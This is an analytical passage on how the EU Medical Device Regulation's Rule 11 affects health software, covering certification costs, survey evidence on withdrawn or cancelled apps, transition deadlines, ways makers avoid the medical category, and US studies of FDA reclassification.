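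Delay also raises the threshold. If the certificate takes 15 months and the app will be out of date in five years regardless, the maker can sell it for only 3.75 years. With both certificates, the maker then needs €100,000 a year, or 5,000 users instead of 4,500. This calculation leaves out wages during the wait, which can easily cost a young company more than the fees. A start-up with nothing else to sell that keeps on three developers at €70,000 a year each spends €262,500 over the 15 months, more than five times the median price of the quality-system certificate.

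### The cost of the class and the cost of the MDR

Not all of this is due to Rule 11, because much of the work is compulsory in Class I too. The notified body's fees are the part that clearly comes from the higher class, with a median of about €144,000 over five years (last row of the table above). The higher class also requires extra staff time from the maker for audits and questions, but the survey doesn't separate this from work required in every class.

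It is harder to separate the time added by a higher class from the time added by the stricter procedure. MedTech Europe (2022), the trade association for device makers, found that certification under the MDR took 13 to 18 months on average, twice as long as under the old directives. Its members have an interest in reporting long delays, but 13 to 18 months is also the most common answer from notified bodies today. So the stricter procedure added perhaps six to nine months for a device that was always in Class IIa. The migraine app went from no wait to the full 13 to 18 months.

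How much of that wait is due to Rule 11 depends on the comparison. If the EU had adopted the MDR without Rule 11, the app would have stayed in Class I and not needed a notified body, so the rule accounts for the whole wait. If the EU had instead added Rule 11 to the old directive, the wait would have been about half as long. The MDR's stricter procedure raises the cost of moving up a class, and Rule 11's broad trigger subjects more products to that procedure. These effects multiply, so a survey of total costs can't cleanly separate them.

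Most of the available surveys don't separate the cost of a higher class from the other costs of the new rules. MedTech Europe's *Report on Administrative Burden under IVDR and MDR* (2025) cites a survey that EY ran for the Commission, in which about 60% of makers of devices and laboratory tests named administrative burden and approval costs as the main regulatory barrier to innovation. More than 70% had put additional resources into compliance because of the new rules. These answers cover everything the two regulations changed. In the institute's survey, makers expected only about 15% of the older devices they still sold to move into a class that requires a notified body for the first time, so most of the costs they reported will have come from products that already needed one.

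The Commission has no figure for the cost of reclassification either. Its staff paper says that the savings from the new classification rules, including the new Rule 11, "cannot be reliably quantified" because cases vary and the data are poor. The paper does estimate savings from many of the procedural changes, such as €1.1 billion a year from ending the routine review of product files. The official case for rewriting Rule 11 therefore rests on proportionality and stakeholder complaints rather than on an estimate of what the current rule costs.

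The Commission's other figures allow a rough comparison for a single small firm. The proposal would cut routine audits to one every two years for makers with a good record, and limit file reviews to cases where the notified body has a reason for one. The Commission's middle assumption is that a fifth of current reviews would remain. On those numbers, yearly fees would fall from about €50,000 to about €14,000 with the app still in Class IIa. That reduction is roughly 70% of what the maker would save in yearly fees by going back to Class I, although the maker would still have to pay for the first certificate and wait for it.

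### How far the figures fit software

Neither the institute nor the Commission gives separate costs for software. The institute doesn't break down costs by product category, and the closest category in the survey combines software with medical equipment, accessories and consumables. The Commission sorts its estimates by risk class and company size. Any figure for a typical app is therefore an inference from data that also cover devices such as bandages, scanners and surgical instruments.

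Some of the differences should make software cheaper to certify. There is no factory to inspect and nothing to sterilise, and makers of some diagnostic apps can test the algorithm on existing images instead of recruiting patients. But frequent updates raise the cost, and a software maker may have few products to share a certificate. The Commission estimates that a Class IIa quality-system certificate covers 83 devices on average, many of them probably sizes or versions of the same product. At that average, a €50,000 certificate costs about €600 per device, while a start-up with a single app pays the full €50,000.

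## Which products were withdrawn, cancelled or frozen

When an app can't earn back the cost of certification, its maker may withdraw it or cancel it before launch. If an older version was already on sale in 2021, the maker can often keep selling that version for years instead, provided it changes little. Surveys count withdrawals and cancellations but mostly miss these frozen products, which look like any other product on the market.

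*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* (Svempe, 2024) reviewed 34 papers from a literature search in November 2022 and sorted the obstacles they described into eight groups, including cost, delay, clinical evidence, classification and limits on software updates. Several papers predicted that manufacturers would drop products, postpone launches or leave the EU. The review also quotes a letter in which the Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that up to 75% of devices in some countries were at risk. By design, the review covers only obstacles, so it does not show how many of the predicted losses occurred.

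### What software makers reported

Svempe (2026), in *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, then asked manufacturers about these obstacles. In February 2025, Svempe collected 691 email addresses of companies with a software product in Eudamed. The invitations went out in April, and 37 bounced. After two reminders, 35 firms had responded, a rate of 5.35%. They came from 13 countries, and 31 were small or medium-sized.

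The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for each share, which shows how uncertain that share would be even if the 35 firms were a random sample.

| What the maker reported | Makers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a launch because of the MDR | 6 of the 26 that had planned one | 23% | 11–42% |
| Dropped at least one existing product because of the MDR | 8 of the 23 that had ever had more than one | 35% | 19–55% |
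| Left, or was leaving, the EU with at least one product it still sold elsewhere | 6 of 35 | 17% | 8–33% |
| Was planning or considering closure because of the regulatory burden | 10 of 35 | 29% | 16–45% |

The paper overstates some of the answers. Its summary describes six companies as exiting the EU market, but the question covered any firm withdrawing even one product. The discussion section refers to companies shutting down, but the ten companies had said only that they were planning or at least considering it.

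Even the lower ends of these intervals would matter, since one software maker in nine cancelling a launch because of the MDR would be a real loss. But the intervals allow only for chance, and with so few replies, firms with a grievance may be heavily over-represented. The survey also misses some losses, because companies that had already closed, or had given up on medical software before registering in Eudamed, could not be on the mailing list. Svempe points out that the share of smaller firms matches the industry's, which is reassuring about size, but the 35 respondents could still have been unusually unhappy.

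The questions were also skewed towards negative answers. Makers rated each obstacle from "no impact" to "severe impact" and could not report that a requirement had helped them. Each firm also decided for itself what counted as a consequence of the MDR. A company that cancelled a weak product in 2023 could honestly blame either a shortage of money or the high cost of a certificate.

Cost was the most common complaint, and 31 of the 35 called its impact significant or severe. Additional time and clinical evidence followed, with 22 each. Svempe compares this with a 2017 pilot survey by Blagec and colleagues, which had 21 responses from a convenience sample. Cost and time were the top complaints there too. The MDR was then four years from taking effect, so those makers were largely describing what they expected. They may have predicted well, but software makers might also name cost and time as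 problems with almost any new regulation.

### The firms whose class went up

Of the 31 firms in Svempe's survey that had operated under the MDD, 15 (48.4%) had to move a product out of Class I. Rule 11 should have affected these firms most, since most of them would have needed a notified body for the first time. Svempe found no statistically significant difference between their ratings of cost, time and clinical evidence and those of the 16 firms whose class had stayed the same (p = 0.42, 0.38 and 0.30). If up-classification made no difference, gaps at least this large would still appear by chance in roughly a third of such surveys.

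The survey was too small to show that up-classification is harmless. With groups of 15 and 16, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about one standard deviation, or roughly a full step on the five-point scale. It would miss a half-step difference about three times in four. The cost ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale, which left the up-classified firms little room to score higher.

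The result is evidence against the view that Rule 11 explains most of the complaints. Firms that had kept their class under the MDR were also unhappy, most likely because the MDR made the requirements harder to meet in every class. Svempe published this comparison only for the burdens. A comparison of cancellations and withdrawals would have been more useful, but at most 14 firms reported either one, too few to support a firm conclusion.

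### What other device makers dropped, and why

The Austrian National Public Health Institute asked 152 medical device makers whether they had stopped making, marketing or supplying any devices for the EU since 2021, and 73 (48%) said yes. The survey covered makers of every kind of device, not only software.

| Reason for dropping a device | Firms naming it |
|---|---|
| Revenue doesn't justify the cost of reapproval under the MDR | 46 |
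| Low sales volume | 37 |
| Low profitability | 19 |
| An updated or new product will replace it | 16 |
| End of the product's life cycle | 14 |
| Other | 5 |
| Higher production costs | 3 |
| Supply chain disruption, or a supplier stopped production | 2 |
| Lack of materials or components | 2 |
| Decision or recommendation by a national authority | 1 |
| Recall or safety concern | 1 |

Firms appear to have dropped devices mainly for financial reasons. Nearly two-thirds of the firms said the revenue didn't justify reapproval, and only one mentioned a recall or a safety concern. A fixed certification cost should have this effect, because it leads firms to drop products with few buyers, however safe they are.

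But firms would have dropped some of these products anyway, because companies routinely retire old devices. The institute has no figure for how many they retired in the five years before 2021. Firms cited retirement or replacement 30 times in total. Even if those answers came from 30 different firms, all among the 46 that named the cost of reapproval, 16 firms would still have named that cost without citing retirement or replacement. So between 16 and 46 firms, or 11% to 30% of the 152, dropped something because of the cost of reapproval and not as part of normal turnover. The lower figure is probably too low, because a firm could have dropped one product because of the cost and another through normal turnover. The other 27 of the 73 didn't mention the cost of reapproval.

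It is also unclear how many products disappeared, because a firm that dropped one size of a surgical screw counts the same as one that dropped everything. The 152 firms together had about 134,000 older devices on the market, counted by catalogue number, or nearly 900 each on average.

The line between cost and safety is also less clear than the table suggests. A maker with poor clinical data has to pay for new studies, so weak evidence appears as a high cost of reapproval. One firm, writing under "other", said it lacked enough clinical data for every use of some absorbable screws and plates, and that new studies would have cost too much for what the products earned. Legislators could reasonably say the law was working as intended, since they wanted makers to prove their claims or stop making them. The firm called the requirement disproportionate. The survey can't show which of them is right,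 because it has no information on how good the dropped devices were. It does show that makers almost never gave known safety problems as their reason, though they have some incentive not to volunteer it.

The survey has no separate figure for software. The broad category that includes software had the most withdrawals, with 23 mentions. The responding companies also sold this category of medical device most often, so it would probably have had the most withdrawals anyway.

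A few of the losses could seriously harm patients. Five of the 73 firms had dropped devices for rare conditions or other very small markets. Since January 2025, makers have had to warn authorities before stopping supply of a device if the interruption could harm patients or public health. By its December 2025 evaluation, the European Commission had counted about 40 such notices, a third of them for devices with no alternative. That is far from the 75% in the doctors' letter, although many decisions about older products were not yet due.

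### Why old software can stay on sale until 2028

The EU has extended the transition to the MDR more than once because, according to the European Commission, notified bodies lacked capacity and many manufacturers were unprepared, so critical devices might have disappeared from the market. The deadline for most legacy devices had been May 2024. Article 120 of the MDR now allows Class III devices and most Class IIb implants with certificates under the old directives to stay on sale until 31 December 2027, and lower classes until 31 December 2028. Software that was self-certified under the MDD and now needs a notified body also has until the end of 2028, whatever its new class.

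The extension applies only if the device still complies with the old directive, poses no unacceptable risk, and undergoes no significant changes to its design or intended purpose. Its maker also had to have a quality management system that met the MDR and an application with a notified body by 26 May 2024, followed by a signed contract by 26 September 2024.

The first effect of these rules is delay. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 can capture products whose makers missed the 2024 dates and had to stop selling them. Makers that met those dates can keep selling while the notified body reviews the file, and can still withdraw the product in 2027 or 2028. If a product has modest sales, its maker could reasonably apply mainly to keep selling it for those extra years. In the institute's survey, 38% of device makers said that no more than a tenth of the products they meant to transfer had an MDR certificate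 by October 2025, while 35% said that more than nine-tenths did. Many of the decisions that will determine how many products the MDR removes were therefore still to come, and withdrawals could cluster just before the deadlines.

Because the law bans significant changes, it can also favour an older algorithm over its replacement for a few years. This matters more for software than for surgical instruments. MDCG's guidance generally lets makers fix errors and close security holes, but not add a new diagnostic function or make a major change to the algorithm. A company that self-certified a mole-checking app in Class I in 2020 and met the 2024 conditions can sell that app until the end of 2028. If it retrains the app on better images and the new model works differently, it needs an MDR certificate before it can sell the improved version. A competitor with a better app also has to wait for a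 certificate.

None of the surveys covered here counts the updates that makers held back, so it is unknown how often this happens. Svempe's review does list limits on updates as a separate obstacle, based on four papers.

Some products also lose functions while staying on the market. Muylle, Van Scharen and colleagues (2024) note in *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices* that when only a few functions make a program a medical device, makers consider removing those functions. The letter gives no numbers and takes this point from another commentary. If a hospital's records software lost its drug-interaction warning this way, a count of products on sale would not show the change.

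### Did the market shrink or grow?

Counting products avoids some of the problems with asking makers. The best counts are for artificial intelligence in radiology, because researchers keep a public register of products with a CE mark. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, listed 100 products from 54 companies in 2020. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the count in 2023 and found 173 products, with only 13 of the original 100 gone. The market clearly did not collapse, although these totals probably overstate its growth. The list gained 86 products, while makers brought only 72 new ones to market from 2020 to 2022. Unless the first months of 2023 were exceptionally busy, some of the rest were older products that the first list had missed.

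New arrivals followed a different course:

| Year | New radiology AI products with a CE mark |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 33 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021 | 24 |
| 2022 | 4 |

The fall is consistent with the MDR taking effect in May 2021. Some of it must be a shift in release dates, since makers had good reason to finish under the old rules, and the 2020 figure may include products that would otherwise have come later. Moving the 11 products by which 2020 exceeded 2019 into the two following years would raise the average for those years to about 20 a year, still well below 33. The queue for MDR certificates explains more of the fall, since a company that applied in mid-2021 could easily have waited until 2023. The register may also lag behind the market, and investors had their own reasons to hold back in 2022. Four products in a year does look like a sharp interruption, but for these reasons it is a poor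 guide to the long-run rate.

*Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology*, a review with counts from October 2024, found 58 radiology products on the European register in Class I under the MDD and one in Class I under the MDR. Rule 11 is the obvious explanation. Most of the 58 are presumably still on sale under the transition rules, but their makers need a notified body's certificate by the end of 2028 or will have to withdraw them. In 2024, it was therefore still unknown how many would be withdrawn.

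*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* covers software that detects bleeding in the brain. It reports that some CE-marked tools were close to the 2024 expiry of their MDD approvals and that none of the companies had disclosed plans to move to the MDR. The review suggests that these tools might have to leave the EU market. That is possible, but the lack of a disclosed plan doesn't show that a product was withdrawn, and the extended transition may cover tools whose original certificates have expired.

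Growth has also continued in Germany, where doctors can prescribe approved health apps and public insurers pay for them. *Digital Health Applications (DiGAs) on a Fast Track* reports that by July 2024 the regulator had admitted 64 apps to the directory since 2020 and removed 8. These admissions came while makers were preparing for the MDR or already subject to it. The MDR may still have been expensive, because a guaranteed payer raises the yearly margin, which can outweigh a high fixed cost.

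Figures on certificates are less helpful. *New data available*, from the consultancy Emergo by UL, compares about 18,500 written agreements between makers and notified bodies with the 21,376 product certificates that had been valid under the old directives. Because the MDR sends more kinds of device to a notified body, the consultancy infers that makers must have discontinued some older ones. That is probably true, but one agreement can cover many devices, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many were discontinued. The European Commission describes the 10,554 MDR certificates issued by October 2024 as comparable to the number under the directives, but its footnote gives 25,034 for the old system.

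### Separating Rule 11 from the rest of the MDR

The Commission's evaluation of the MDR and its sister law on laboratory tests concludes that nobody can yet credibly estimate how far the two Regulations alone have affected the availability of devices. The Commission had no consistent data from before the MDR, so it could not work out how the market would have developed without the new law. The pandemic and supply chain disruptions also affected the industry in the same years. Isolating the effect of a single classification rule within one of the Regulations is harder still.

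Up-classification may have played a larger part in the withdrawals than the institute's data suggest. Only 15% of makers' older devices were due to need a notified body for the first time, and 96 of the 152 firms had none of these. But the question covered only devices that makers planned to carry over to the MDR, so it missed any product dropped because its class went up. The list of reasons also had no entry for a higher class. One firm wrote it in under "other", describing a move to Class III.

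Radiology provides somewhat better evidence, because the near-disappearance of Class I is a direct result of Rule 11. The rule explains at most part of the fall in new products, since products that would have been in Class IIa under the MDD also had to meet the MDR's stricter requirements and wait in the same queue. Estimating Rule 11's share would require comparing new launches of software that used to belong in Class I with launches of software that always needed a notified body. If the first fell much further than the second, the difference would be a fair estimate of the rule's effect.

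People with different interests also describe availability differently. Manufacturers raise concerns most often. Among hospital pharmacists, 61% reported shortages in their hospitals, though shortages can also have causes other than certification, such as a factory fire or a missing component. Of the 16 private citizens who answered the Commission's public consultation on this point, 15 had had no trouble getting a device they wanted or needed. Sixteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and patients would not notice the absence of an app that was never launched.

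Better counts should soon be possible. New devices have had to be registered in Eudamed since 28 May 2026, and according to Casus Consulting's *EUDAMED trainings from the EU Commission* (2026), makers had until 28 November 2026 to register those already on the market. Registration was largely voluntary before that, so a rise in software entries could mean only that more companies had registered. With both deadlines past, researchers can use a nearly full list of medical software to track which entries remain after the end of 2028. Products that makers gave up between 2021 and 2026 may never have been on the list.

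## How developers avoid the medical category

A company that can't justify the price of a certificate can keep its app on the market by changing the product, or only what it says about the product, so that the software no longer counts as a medical device or no longer needs a notified body. The maker of the migraine app could turn it into a headache diary that stores entries but makes no predictions. It could also keep the predictions and sell them as wellness tips. Either change might avoid the fees and the wait, but the second would leave users with predictions that no outside body has checked.

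### Why the stated purpose decides

The EU's Court of Justice settled the main legal point in 2012 when it held that nobody can require certification of a product that its maker did not conceive for medical purposes, as Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012) recounts. The case involved two makers of equipment that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. The Dutch company BioSemi sold its system to researchers in cognitive science and stated that it was not for diagnosing or treating disease. Its competitor Brain Products, which had a CE mark for a similar system, argued that BioSemi needed one too because the equipment could be used for diagnosis.

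The Court was interpreting the old directive, but the ruling carries over to the MDR. The MDR's definition of a device refers to "specific medical purposes", words that the disputed passage of the directive lacked.

However, the ruling left open whether a product whose nature allows only a medical use should count as a device whatever its maker calls it. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it decides, had suggested that it should, but the Court did not take this up. Covington adds that it is unclear what happens when a maker sells a product with a non-medical label to a clinic for medical use.

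In July 2026 the Court held in *Diagramm Halbach*, a case about blank patient wristbands, that a product is a medical device only if it has both a medical purpose stated by its maker and an objective medical function. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) concludes that a maker can't take a real medical device out of the MDR by deleting the medical language.

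The judgment supports that conclusion only in part. The wristbands had no medical function, so the Court did not have to decide how to treat a product that has one but whose maker disclaims it. If both elements are necessary, such a product still lacks one. But the Court also said that a maker's statements must be read as the customer would understand them and cannot determine the purpose on their own. A maker that advertises help with heart disease and disclaims diagnosis in the small print has probably still stated a medical purpose.

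### Which makers have a reason to avoid it

The incentive depends heavily on who buys the software. Svempe asked the 35 software makers in the 2025 survey whether a CE certificate is worthwhile for different kinds of buyers.

| Buyer | Certification is worthwhile | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consumers | 8 of 35 (22.9%) | 16 of 35 (45.7%) |
| Medical professionals, institutions, governments or insurers | 21 to 24 of 35 (60–68.6%) | 1 to 4 of 35 (2.9–11.4%) |

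The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few firms (p = 0.006 between consumers and medical professionals, and below 0.001 between consumers and the other buyers). The same firms answered for every buyer, so a general dislike of the MDR can't explain the gap. Since the 2017 pilot survey, makers' view of certification had not changed for consumer products but had improved for products sold to medical professionals.

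Svempe hypothesised that makers of low-risk consumer tools choose the wellness market to avoid certification. The survey supports the motive but provides little evidence of the behaviour, because its mailing list came from the EU's device database and so left out firms that had gone straight to the wellness market. Those firms presumably value certification even less, so the true share among all makers of health apps could well be below 22.9%.

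The launch condition from the discussion of costs can be adapted to this choice. A maker that could lawfully sell its app either way should certify only if

*(d − w) × T > F + c × T + L*

where *d* is the yearly margin as a certified device, *w* the yearly margin as a wellness product, and the other terms are as before. With the median costs of a quality-system certificate over five years, and no allowance for delay, certification has to add more than €40,000 a year. Suppose an app would earn €60,000 a year as a device and €45,000 as a wellness product. It could afford the certificate, but the certificate would add only €15,000 a year, so its maker does better to avoid it. Avoidance can therefore attract products that the fees would never have driven off the market.

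Insurers and hospitals can make *w* close to zero by refusing to buy anything without a CE mark. Consumers rarely insist on one. An innovator quoted in *Navigating Medical Device Certification* (Baines, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2022) said that patients "really have no idea" about certification.

### Wellness labels and missing features

As with the step counter sold for heart failure, whether software counts as medical or wellness often depends on how it is described. According to MDCG, an app that gives people with depression exercises chosen to reduce their symptoms is a medical device. A maker could offer much the same exercises for everyday stress without being covered by medical device law, even though some of the people who download them will be depressed.

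Other makers change the product itself. Baines and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the UK and EU, including nine innovators from small and medium-sized firms, five consultants and three notified bodies. One innovator was keeping a product in Class I "on purpose". A consultant said some companies quickly change a product's intended use or how it works to keep it out of the rules, and end up with a "less feature rich product". An investor saw an advantage in the unclear rules, because "you can build your own story that it's a class I device".

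These interviews show that avoidance happens, but not how often. The participants were volunteers, and some of the researchers were affiliated with ORCHA, a company that reviews health apps and so has an interest in the subject. The interviews also took place when makers were still getting used to the MDR.

Makers can sometimes put a feature in a separate module instead of deleting it. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* advises companies to review their software function by function to decide where to split it. A program that transcribes a consultation and drafts a referral letter can count as administrative. If it also ranks possible diagnoses, the ranking feature is probably a medical device, and the maker can certify it separately or leave it out.

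### Software that hospitals write for themselves

Article 5 of the MDR exempts hospitals and other health institutions from most of the law for devices they both make and use. The software is still a medical device and must meet the general safety requirements, but no notified body reviews it. The hospital must have an appropriate quality management system and publish a declaration about the device, and it may not transfer the device to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale.

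The exemption requires that the market offer no equivalent product, so a hospital has a stronger case for writing its own software when a company drops a niche program over certification costs, as in the withdrawals described earlier. A university hospital with programmers might manage this, but a small hospital probably could not, and it can't simply adopt the larger hospital's version. Even offering an app to clinicians outside the organisation may bring the duties of an importer or distributor, according to Casus Consulting's *MDCG Guidance 2025-4*.

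### General-purpose chatbots

Makers of general-purpose chatbots don't need to relabel anything, because they never claimed a medical purpose. A person can describe chest pain to ChatGPT and get an answer, but a dedicated symptom checker that gave the same answer would be a medical device. Law for Health and Life's *Regulatory gaps in AI-powered medical chatbots* (2025) contrasts the certification required of purpose-built medical chatbots such as confIAnce with people's growing reliance on tools like ChatGPT. A trigger based on purpose thus puts the heavier burden on companies that openly build for one medical task.

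This position is harder to defend when a developer makes a product for health. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It uses people's own health records to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI includes a disclaimer, quoted in Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026), that the product is "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition".

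Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether a disclaimer can keep software out of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). *Emerging shadow health systems* (2026) argues that disclaimers and product descriptions can do so, because the Court looks to what the maker intends. *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, by the Austrian law firm DORDA, argues that a chatbot that analyses symptoms or sorts patients by urgency is a device however its maker markets it. That goes further than the law's definition of intended purpose, which rests on the maker's own statements, including its advertising. A disclaimer is therefore weak if the maker's other material invites people to share their blood test results, and stronger if the maker promotes the chatbot for general use, from recipes to tax questions.

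The official test of whether software serves individual patients also makes ChatGPT Health harder to defend as non-medical than an ordinary chatbot, because an answer based on someone's own records is directed at that person.

OpenAI at first held ChatGPT Health back from the UK and EU instead of relying on the disclaimer there. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported that the company was delaying the product until it had worked through additional compliance measures. *Emerging shadow health systems* interprets this as a sign that providers expect trouble in the grey area around device law. That is plausible, but EU privacy rules on health records could also have caused the delay.

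### How common and how risky uncertified tools are

There is no count of the makers that have avoided the category, because the EU's device database lists only products whose makers accept that they are devices. Many health apps never go before a notified body, either because they are in Class I or because their makers don't regard them as devices. This doesn't show how many would have been certified under a narrower rule.

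The literature on chatbots mostly describes the legal gap and the growth in use. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review from February 2025, notes that language models can escape device regulation if their makers did not design them for medical purposes, and that people are using them in medicine through this gap. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that general-purpose models carry statements against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly uses them that way. It concludes that existing models probably do not meet the device rules. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) also points to health applications built on language models, some of which were already on sale.

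Evidence of harm is weaker. AI CERTs, a training company, writes that researchers in February 2026 found ChatGPT Health had misdirected many urgent cases. This account is second-hand, and a count of wrong answers would not show the chatbot's net effect, which depends on whether someone with chest pain would otherwise have called an ambulance, searched the web or waited until morning. Certification would not guarantee good advice, but it would force the maker to collect evidence about its errors and report serious incidents.

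### When avoidance is harmless

Whether avoidance matters depends on whether the same information still reaches the same people.

| Route | Does the risky output still reach users? | Device duties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | No | None, or those of Class I |
| Wellness label or disclaimer only | Yes | None, if the label holds up |
| Hospital's own software | Yes, in one institution | Safety requirements and quality management |
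| General-purpose chatbot | Yes, when people ask | None |

A headache diary that makes no forecasts can't give a false one, so there is nothing to assess, but people who would have benefited from a good forecast don't get one. Makers who cut features could remove useful functions as well as dangerous ones, and Baines and colleagues list lower quality and safety among the results.

If developers change only the label, the rule doesn't achieve its purpose, and a broad trigger can leave patients with less protection than a narrow one. Under the MDD, the migraine app could be a Class I device, which had basic duties but no outside check. Rule 11 removed that cheaper option. The maker must now choose between Class IIa and leaving device law altogether, and if it leaves, even the Class I duties no longer apply. General consumer and privacy laws still apply, but neither requires evidence that a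 forecast works.

This argument is strongest for low-risk apps sold to consumers. A mole-checking app would be much harder to describe as a wellness product, because looking for melanoma is plainly a medical use. So the products that avoid the medical category may mostly be those that least needed to be in it, which would limit the damage. Chatbots are the exception, because people can ask them about a mole, a migraine or a stroke.

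### How regulators and courts respond

MDCG's updated guidance tells makers to describe every medical function unambiguously in the intended purpose. National authorities can use a common process, the Helsinki procedure, to settle disputes over whether a product is a medical device and which class it belongs to. Osborne Clarke expects this and related work to reduce the number of borderline cases that reach the courts. The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop in February 2026 on how broad an intended purpose should be for AI, according to its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*.

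EU guidance from 2025 also encourages app stores to separate medical device apps from lifestyle and wellness apps, according to Hogan Lovells' *New MDCG guidance clarifies rules for medical device software*. Apple has partly done this. MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status* (2026) explains that developers of existing health apps must declare by early 2027 whether their app is a regulated device, or they can no longer submit updates. The store page of a declared device will show its maker's registration number and safety information.

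The declaration could give researchers their first rough count of health apps that claim not to be devices. But developers fill it in themselves, and ORCHA objects in *Apple’s new medical device labels* that "visibility is not the same as validation". ORCHA sells validation, but the objection is fair, because a maker that has already decided to call its app a wellness product will declare that it isn't a device.

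Competitors may be a more serious threat to such a maker. German law lets companies and trade associations sue for unfair competition when a company breaches market rules, and a firm that has paid for a certificate has good reason to sue one that hasn't. In June 2024 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg ruled in a case between two health app companies. The defendant's app let patients send photographs and other information about a skin condition to a dermatologist, who made the diagnosis. Taylor Wessing's *Zur Risikoklassifizierung von Gesundheitsapps* (2024) reports that the court required certification in Class IIa, even though the app only passed on patient data in a structured form.

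That reading is hard to reconcile with the EU Court's position, restated in the wristband case, that software which only collects or transmits data is not a device. The structured questions may set this software apart, since they shape what the doctor sees. Until a higher court settles the question, a German maker that relies on an administrative or wellness label risks an injunction from a rival. A maker that sells only in countries without such suits mainly has to worry about whether the authorities notice.

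## What studies with a comparison group show about device rules and innovation

When a software company blames the MDR for a cancelled launch, nobody can observe whether it would have launched the product under the old directive. Economists estimate the effect of a rule change with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how affected products and similar unaffected products developed over time. If the two groups had followed similar trends for years and diverged only after the change, the size of that divergence is a reasonable estimate of the change's effect.

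Nobody seems to have published a study with a comparison group on the MDR, let alone on Rule 11. The closest evidence is from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved whole types of device into a lower class. Rule 11 did the opposite, so applying the American results to Europe requires some care.

### When the FDA lowers a device's class

The US sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class I devices generally only register their facilities. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show the FDA that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices generally need full approval backed by clinical evidence. In a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average reported cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million in Class II and $75 million in Class III.

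In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Rogers (2025) studied device types moved from Class III to II and from Class II to I. The Class III group consists of the 12 types that the FDA moved on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography systems. Rogers left out types that manufacturers had petitioned the FDA to move. Patent filings for those types jumped in the year of the announcement, so the manufacturers had probably petitioned when they already had something to sell. The moves out of Class II date from 1996 and 1998 and cover items such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing.

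Rogers matched each affected device type to the two never-reclassified types most similar to it over the previous five years, on measures such as the numbers of patents and newly patenting firms. As a check, Rogers also compared affected types with devices for similar conditions. For example, daily-wear contact lenses were compared with extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III. In a further check, Rogers used types that the FDA reclassified only after the study period as the comparison group. In the decade before reclassification, trends in the affected and matched types did not diverge.

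The changes below are relative to the matched types.

| Per device type and year | III to II: before | III to II: change | II to I: before | II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (could be chance) |
| New firms patenting | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| New products submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | no data | no data |
| Firms submitting their first device | 0.07 | +0.42 | no data | no data |
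| Hospitalisations in injury reports | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |

Moving device types from Class III to II raised patents by about 140% relative to the matched types and by close to 300% relative to the other two comparison groups. The number of newly submitted products quadrupled almost at once, while patents climbed over several years. Companies apparently had finished products ready to submit, some of them already on sale in Europe, and began new research later.

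Submissions of new devices rose by about 850% among firms with the least FDA experience, which had started from very few, and by about 50% among the most experienced. Rogers also checked whether the new firms were subsidiaries of large companies. Of 20 new makers of spinal implants, only one was.

The effect of moving from Class II to I was smaller and less certain. The 62% rise in patents could be due to chance in the preferred comparison, and it disappeared when Rogers counted only patents in the main medical category. Rogers found patents by searching for the words in the FDA's description of each device, which also picks up related technology such as drugs. The evidence for the 72% rise in new firms patenting is stronger.

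Rogers also reports that prices of outpatient procedures using the deregulated devices fell by 32%, a logarithmic figure that corresponds to a fall of about 27%. The estimate is based on 15 device types and only two years of earlier price data. It also used a language model to match devices to procedures. When professional medical coders did the matching, the fall was about 13%. Prices probably did fall, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

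### Did injuries rise or fall?

Rogers concludes that serious injuries did not increase after devices moved to Class II and fell after devices moved to Class I. The data support this conclusion less well than they support the findings on innovation.

For moves to Class I, reported hospitalisations started at 0.14 per device type a year and fell by 1.8 relative to the comparison group, because reports on the comparison devices rose much faster. The FDA's injury database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the first moves took place. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler of the Brookings Institution raised this problem with an earlier draft. Rogers now accepts that the change in reporting probably inflated the early decline, but shows that serious reports from people other than manufacturers also fell relative to the comparison group. Recalls eventually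 fell by about half too, though recall data only begin in 2000, after the moves.

Rogers attributes the safer products to legal liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave makers considerable protection against injury lawsuits, which they lost when their devices moved to Class I. Large firms with assets to lose improved safety most. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 additional device types to Class I without materially changing their makers' liability, and Rogers found no change in serious injuries or recalls. More firms still entered the market. Rogers calls this a near doubling, but also reports about five extra firms a year on a base of 11.9, which is closer to a 40% increase.

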